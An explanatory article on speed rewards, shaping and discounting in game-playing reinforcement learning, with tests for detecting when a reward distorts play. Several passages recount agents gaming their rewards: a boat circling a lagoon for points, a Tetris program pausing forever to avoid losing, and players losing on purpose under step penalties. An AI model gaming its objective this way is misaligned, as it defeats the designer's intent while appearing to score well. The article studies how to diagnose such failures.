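- risky squares next to empty corners
- discs exposed to empty squares
- secure edges

They compared a standard AlphaZero program with three others. The first used the hints in its search, adding 0.15 times the change in potential on the last move to the network's value estimate whenever the search reached a new position. The second had an extra network output that learned to predict the potential, to try to teach the network useful features. The weight of this task in training fell from 1 to 0.1 over 20 rounds. The third used both methods.

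Boeckx and Neyt counted how many rounds of training each program needed to win 75% of its games against Edax, a strong Othello program, set to level 30. They switched off the hints for these tests. Using hints only in the search was slightly worse than using none. The extra output helped a little, but not consistently. Only the combination of the two always beat the standard program, and its lead shrank as the number of simulations per move increased. They attribute this to a deeper search finding good strategies without guidance.

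These results provide little evidence about the theorem, because neither method adds shaping to the reward. The network's value estimate still learns only from the final result. The search adds only the change in potential on the last move of each line, whereas proper shaping would add the changes along the whole line. A line that gives away two corners and then gains some mobility on its last move therefore gets a bonus. The network learns its move probabilities from this search's visit counts, so the bias can enter training.

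As a next step, Boeckx and Neyt suggest shaping the result z before training. With γ = 1, correct shaping would train the network to predict z − Φ(position), the difference between the result and the hint's forecast. Adding the potential Φ(position) back to the prediction would recover the usual value. In a self-play search that reverses the sign at every ply, the program would also have to calculate both potentials in a move's shaping reward from the same player's point of view. Otherwise it would add them instead of subtracting one from the other.

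### OpenAI Five's fading rewards

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, used many more hints. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OpenAI based them loosely on potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee did not apply. Several features of the reward prevented it.

A character earned 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained and kept that reward even if it later spent or lost the gold. The bicycle's reward had the same flaw, but here the program had less room to exploit it because it was penalised for dying and had the enemies' rewards subtracted from its own.

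*Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018) describes an earlier version in which the rewards for health and buildings were the increase in their score from one moment to the next. These rewards are close to changes in potential, but they lack the discount factor and are not deducted at the end of the game.

A further problem arose because OpenAI multiplied the intermediate rewards by a factor that fell by 40% every ten minutes of game time. Suppose a team gains one point of score at minute 10 and loses it at minute 30. The gain adds 0.6 to its reward and the loss subtracts 0.216, so the team keeps 0.384 despite ending where it began. If a potential faded at the same rate instead, the team would lose 0.384 between minutes 10 and 30 as the point lost its value, and 0.216 when it lost the point, which together cancel the 0.6 it gained. To fade hints without changing the best strategy, a designer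 has to multiply the potentials by the factor, not the rewards.

In the 2018 description, the factor multiplies all rewards, with no exception for winning. Destroying the enemy's main building, which wins the game, was worth 10 points before scaling. It would therefore have been worth 3.6 points at minute 20 and 1.3 at minute 40, a strong incentive to win quickly. In the 2019 version, 5 points for the win itself stayed fixed, and only the 5 points for the building's health shrank over time. The total was 6.8 at minute 20 and 5.6 at minute 40. Winning at minute 40 instead of minute 20 now reduced the reward by 17% rather than 64%, before applying the learner's own discount.

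The fading also made winning more valuable relative to the other rewards. Destroying a barracks earned 6 points at full value, more than the fixed reward for winning. By minute 40 it earned 0.8, less than a sixth of the win reward, so winning mattered most in long games.

OpenAI Five reached superhuman play without such a guarantee, but nobody can infer from the reward alone that the best policy for collecting it is also the best policy for winning. In one small experiment, OpenAI rewarded only the result. The program learned much more slowly but still consistently beat a hand-coded opponent. It seemed weaker in the early game and better at coordinating fights later. OpenAI also lengthened the discount's time horizon from three minutes to an hour for this run, so the difference in style may not come from the missing hints alone.

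## Signs that a speed reward has gone wrong, and tests that reveal it

When nobody can prove that a reward leaves the best strategy unchanged, the designer has to judge it by how the trained player behaves. A player trained on a badly set reward may lose games on purpose to finish early, or may never finish. In both cases it helps to compare the reward for making one more move with the reward for ending the game.

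### Losing on purpose

Suppose a player can either win in 40 moves or lose in 2. With a penalty of c per move, the win returns 1 − 40c and the loss returns −1 − 2c, so the loss is better when c is above 2/38, or about 0.053. A draw in 2 moves returns −2c, which is better than the win once c is above half that value, about 0.026. A designer who raises c gradually should see needless quick draws before deliberate losses.

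These figures assume the win is certain. If the player wins with probability p and otherwise loses, after 40 moves in either case, playing on returns 2p − 1 − 40c. Losing in 2 moves returns more whenever p is below 19c. At c = 0.02, the player should lose quickly if its chance of winning such a position is below 38%.

Beginners are at greater risk. A beginner that wins only a tenth of these games does better by losing quickly at any c above about 0.005, and it then gets little practice at winning. This may have happened to the card players in *SkyNet*, whose early policies often just ended the game as fast as possible.

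Discounts and quick-win bonuses still reward a win more than a loss, so a player that gives away guaranteed wins probably has too large a per-step penalty or a sign error in its search.

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions* shows how behaviour changes in stages as the penalty for each step grows. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square walled off. The exit in the top right corner gives a reward of +1, and the exit directly below it gives −1. Each step has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction, a 10% chance of slipping to the left and a 10% chance of slipping to the right. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is.

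The table gives the best policy at several step costs. The last column gives the chance that a learner starting from the third square of the bottom row, where the short and long routes to +1 divide, ends at the −1 exit.

| Step cost | Best policy | Chance of ending at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0, so each step pays | Avoid both exits for ever | 0% |
| 0 to 0.0221 | Take no risks | 0% |
| 0.04 | Take the long way round | 2.6% |
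| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to +1 | 13.5% |
| Above 1.6284 | Take the nearest exit, good or bad | 99% |

The chapter mentions six more optimal policies for other ranges. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) shows the agent still heading for the +1 exit from the square beside the −1 exit at the highest time penalties. At a penalty of 2, however, that returns about −3.9, compared with −3.6 for walking into the −1 exit.

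In the bottom right corner, the agent is one step from the −1 exit and four from the +1 exit. If it never slipped, the −1 exit would be better whenever the penalty per step was above 2/3, because it saves three steps and loses 2 points. Slips make the route to the +1 exit longer and riskier, so the agent switches to the −1 exit before the penalty reaches 0.5.

The time penalty does harm well before it is large enough to make the agent head for the bad exit. At a penalty of 0.1, the agent still aims for +1 from every square, but it takes the shortcut and fails 13.5% of the time. A designer who checked only for deliberate losses would miss this.

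### Never finishing

An agent that earns a reward for each step has no reason to leave the grid. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner with a similar incentive in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would assume the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course.

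The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. Like the bicycle learner, the boat kept the points it gained on every lap.

A speed reward might not have stopped the boat from circling. If circling earns 0.05 per step, a penalty above 0.05 per step would make it a loss, but with a smaller penalty the boat would still gain by circling.

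A discount is less reliable. Circling for ever is worth 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.99. At that discount, finishing is worth 8.2 from 20 steps away and 3.7 from 100 steps away, so the boat should finish when it is near the line and circle otherwise. At γ = 0.999, circling is worth 50, so the boat should never finish.

Another program avoided the end of a game by pausing it. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a program that plays Nintendo games without being trained on a reward. It uses a short recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tend to rise, then searches for button presses that raise them further.

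In Tetris, the program stacked the pieces badly and never completed a line. Murphy suggests that it hurried because each piece it placed earned a few points. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused and never resumed, which put off defeat indefinitely.

A losing player trained with a discount has a similar reason to pause. A step penalty removes that reason only if it applies during pauses as well as to moves in the game.

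The program also paused in Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles. On its last life it waited for about a thousand frames, until its random search found a good way to continue, and then killed three monsters. Earlier in the game it had wasted its spare lives, apparently because dying was a quick way to get back to the corner of the screen. Whether the program wasted lives or stalled seems to have depended on what followed a death.

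### Measuring wins and speed separately

OpenAI's boat would have looked like a success on a graph of its score. A speed reward can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose a player trained with c = 0.01 goes from winning 90% of its games to winning 70%, while the average game shortens from 80 moves to 30 and there are no draws. Its average return rises from 0 to 0.1, although it loses three times as many games.

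The designer should therefore score test games by the win-only reward, whatever reward the player trained on, and report game length separately. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a theoretical reason. It calls two rewards "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. Unless two rewards rank all policies in the same order, they can be unhackable across every policy, including those that make random choices, only if one of the rewards is constant.

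Even a tiny step cost is therefore "hackable". With c = 0.0001, a policy that wins 49.9% of its games in 50 moves has a return of −0.007, which is higher than the −0.01 of a policy that wins 50% in 100 moves. A small enough step cost protects the best policies, as shown earlier, but training usually ends with a policy that is not quite the best, so the designer still has to measure the win rate.

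Average game length can also mislead. If a player loses 40% of its games and starts losing them in 10 moves instead of 60, its average game gets 20 moves shorter even if its wins are no faster. It is better to report the lengths of wins, draws and losses separately, along with the share of games that reach the move limit.

Even the average length of wins can be misleading, because a weaker player may win only the easy games. Suppose one player wins 50 easy games in 30 moves each and 30 hard games in 80 moves each, an average of about 49 moves. Another player wins only the 50 easy games, also in 30 moves each. Its average is much lower, but it didn't win any game faster than the first player did. To avoid this error, the designer can start both players from the same positions and compare lengths only where both won.

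A change in speed also takes far fewer games to detect than a small fall in the win rate. Suppose the designer plays 100 games with each of two players, and game lengths have a standard deviation of 20 moves. The designer can then measure the difference in average length to within about 6 moves, but the difference in win rate only to within about 14 percentage points if both players win about half their games. Detecting a fall from 50% to 48% takes about 5,000 games with each player. A small test can therefore show that a speed reward shortens games but miss the harm it does to the win rate.

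### Varying the strength of the reward

A designer can find where harm begins by training several players that differ only in c or γ, including one with no speed reward. *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) describes a result by Smallwood that helps interpret such a test. In a problem with finitely many positions and moves, the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into a finite number of ranges, each with its own best policy. The best policies for neighbouring ranges differ in only one position.

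In an example with four positions, the best policy changes when the discount factor γ is about 0.38 and again at about 0.91, but stays the same between those values. A designer who varies γ can therefore expect the learner's behaviour to stay constant over some ranges and change suddenly between them, though imperfect training will blur these changes. Because each change alters the policy's choice in only one position, the first harmful one may barely affect the overall win rate.

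The designer should space the values by a constant factor, such as 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 for c. In the grid example, the step costs at which behaviour changes range from 0.0221 to 1.6284, a factor of more than 70, so evenly spaced values could easily miss the lower ones. For a discount γ, the designer should space 1 − γ the same way.

The range should also include at least one step penalty high enough to clearly do harm. If the win rate stays flat even at that value, the test probably can't detect the problem. Training each player several times from different random seeds helps separate the effect of the reward from luck.

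### Positions that test the trade-off

Whole games may rarely reach the positions where a speed reward changes the best move, so it is more efficient to start from such positions. The most direct test offers a safe win in D moves and a gamble that ends the game in d moves, winning with probability q and otherwise losing. Under the win-only reward, the player should never take the gamble. With a step cost of c, it should gamble when

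q > 1 − c(D − d)/2.

With c = 0.005, D = 50 and d = 10, the threshold is 90%. The designer can set up positions with different odds and see where the player starts to gamble. If it gambles at 85%, it is behaving as if the step cost were at least 0.0075. The extra impatience might come from a discount in the training settings or from errors in the network's estimates.

Dice games make it easy to set the odds. In a game without chance, the designer can program an opponent to miss a particular threat with a fixed probability. The player must have trained against that opponent to learn the odds.

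The player's behaviour in lost positions shows which kind of speed reward it learned from, because a step cost makes it lose quickly, a discount makes it delay the loss, and a quick-win bonus does neither. The test should also include positions that only look lost, where one difficult move saves the game. If the player misses that move more often than a player trained without a speed reward, it may have learned to give up too soon.

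Changing the move limit tests whether the agent accounts for the time left. In *Making Complex Decisions*, an agent on the third square of the bottom row must take the shortcut if it has only three steps left. It then has a 0.8³ chance, or about 51%, of reaching +1 in time. With 100 steps left, it has time for the long way round.

A designer can run a similar test by giving the player the same winning position with 20, 50 and 200 moves left. If the safe win takes 40 moves, the player should gamble with 20 moves left and play safe with 50 or 200. If it gambles with 200 left, its speed reward is probably too strong.

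If the player's wins always come just before the limit, even when the designer raises it, the speed reward is having little effect. Tests that change the limit work best with limits used in training. A network trained only with a limit of 100 moves may play badly with 200 moves left because the input is unfamiliar.

### Using solved endgames

Endgame tables are the most exact test because they give the correct result of every move. Haque and colleagues' comparison of Leela Chess Zero with such tables is a good example of how to count mistakes that change the result. They ran the search on a single thread and switched off a feature that abandons unpromising moves early, to make the results repeatable and the search closer to AlphaZero's.

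Without any search, the strong network made about 47,600 mistakes, compared with 714 with 400 simulations per move. A designer should test the network both with and without search, because search can hide faults that a speed reward has introduced into the network.

Haque and colleagues didn't measure how often Leela keeps a win but moves further from mate, leaving that for future work. A designer can measure this by looking up the distance to mate before and after each winning move. If the distance should fall from 31 plies to 30 but rises to 36 instead, the move has wasted 6 plies.

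A good speed reward should reduce the average number of wasted plies without increasing the number of mistakes that change the result. The same table can show how many plies a losing player gives away by not choosing the longest defence.

Linking mistakes to a speed reward requires a comparison with a player trained without it, because a single move can't show whether the player chose it to win faster or misjudged the position. A speed reward could also cause mistakes indirectly. Haque and colleagues found that the network without search made more errors at distances from mate for which the tables contain few positions. If faster wins make long endings rarer in training, the player might get worse at them. Haque and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave counting such positions in the training games to future work.

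### What play can reveal about the aim

An agent's choices depend on its discount factor γ, so an observer can sometimes infer γ from them. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either take a reward of 1 now or receive a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting one step later. Taking the reward now is worth 1 and waiting is worth γ/(1 − γ), so an agent that waits must have a γ of at least 0.5.

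The method assumes that the observer knows the rewards, the odds and the agent's choice in every position. It compares the agent's policy with each policy that differs in a single position and finds the discount factors at which the two are equally good. It then checks whether the agent's policy is the best at those discount factors and between them. The result is one or more ranges of discount factors.

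Watching the same agent in different problems narrows the range of possible γ values. In simulations with up to 100 positions, the rewards and odds changed over 20 stages while the agent kept a γ of 0.9. The widest final range was 0.87 to 0.91.

A real player's discount is harder to infer because its policy isn't exactly optimal. In the four-position example, one policy is optimal only when γ is above about 0.91, but its value is within 10% of the optimum for any γ from 0.09 upwards. An observer who sees this policy and allows for errors of that size learns almost nothing about the discount.

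The observer may also be wrong about the form of the speed reward. Suppose a player with a sure win in 50 moves refuses a 10-move gamble with an 80% chance of winning but accepts one with a 90% chance. Either a discount factor between about 0.987 and 0.994 or a step cost between 0.005 and 0.01 would explain both choices. The player's behaviour in lost positions can distinguish the two explanations.

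In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out how much remains uncertain about a reward even with unlimited data. A player that always chooses the best moves reveals only which moves are best, and many rewards can make the same moves best. For example, if the fastest win is always the safest too, perfect play looks the same with a small step cost as with none.

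A player's errors can reveal more about its reward. Skalse and colleagues also consider a player that makes better moves more often, with probabilities that depend in a known way on how much better they are. Its choices show how strongly it prefers one move to another. An observer who knows the discount factor and the odds can then work out the reward, except for two kinds of change that don't affect those choices. One is potential-based shaping, and the other moves reward between the chance outcomes of a move without changing the average. Since a speed reward can't be potential-based, such a player's choices should reveal a per-step penalty.

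Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that are also rewarded for keeping their choices varied. They show that observing such an agent with the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different problems, can reveal the reward up to an unknown constant. In a game that ends, a constant added to the reward for every move acts as a penalty for each move. But an observer who accounts for there being no reward after the game ends should be able to work out the constant too.

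All these methods depend on a correct account of how the player turns its aim into moves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the usual accounts are too simple for people. Most assume a constant discount factor, for instance, while behavioural studies suggest that people's discount rates fall as the wait gets longer. An observer may also mistake a game-playing program's dawdling near the move limit for patience, when the program's network doesn't receive the move count and so has no information that time is running out.

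Murphy's program shows how this uncertainty can matter in practice. It inferred its aim from recorded play, in which the score rose but so did memory values unrelated to success. In Tetris, these apparently included counters that increased every frame. In Bubble Bobble, Murphy thinks paused states probably looked like modest progress because values such as the position in the music kept rising. Rising counters and real progress fitted the recording equally well, but they favoured very different play once the program could pause.

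### A bad reward or a different aim

A player can also fail to do what the designer wants even though the reward is right. In CoinRun, a platform video game, the player earns its reward by reaching a coin. Researchers trained a player on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then moved the coin for the test. The player often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end, which in training had earned the same reward as reaching the coin. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

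The designer can find the cause of a failure by comparing the reward the player earned with what the intended behaviour would have earned in the same situation. OpenAI's boat earned more by circling than it could have by racing, so the reward caused the failure, and more training would only have made the boat better at circling. The CoinRun player passed up a reward it could easily have collected, so the reward was not the problem.

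Too little training can also make a player miss rewards, as it did for the learners that let games time out in the opposition game. But the CoinRun player could already run and jump through the levels well. More training on the same levels would not favour one aim over the other, because both earn the same reward there. To correct this, the designer would have to put the coin in different places during training.

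Something similar could happen with a speed reward. Suppose a player in the opposition game trains with a step cost, and from every training position, running for the far rank wins sooner than capturing the other king. Learning to win quickly would then earn the same reward as learning to run for the far rank.

A test position where a capture wins in 3 plies and a run wins in 9 would distinguish these aims. A player that runs earns 6c less than one that captures. Raising c would increase that difference, but it wouldn't change the player's behaviour if such positions never came up in training.

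The designer should also check that the player knows how to capture, using positions where only a capture wins, much as Lovering and colleagues did with connections in Hex. If the player captures when it must, and takes the shorter of two runs when both win, it knows the move and responds to speed. In that case it has probably learned to prefer running, and the remedy is to include training positions where a capture wins sooner.
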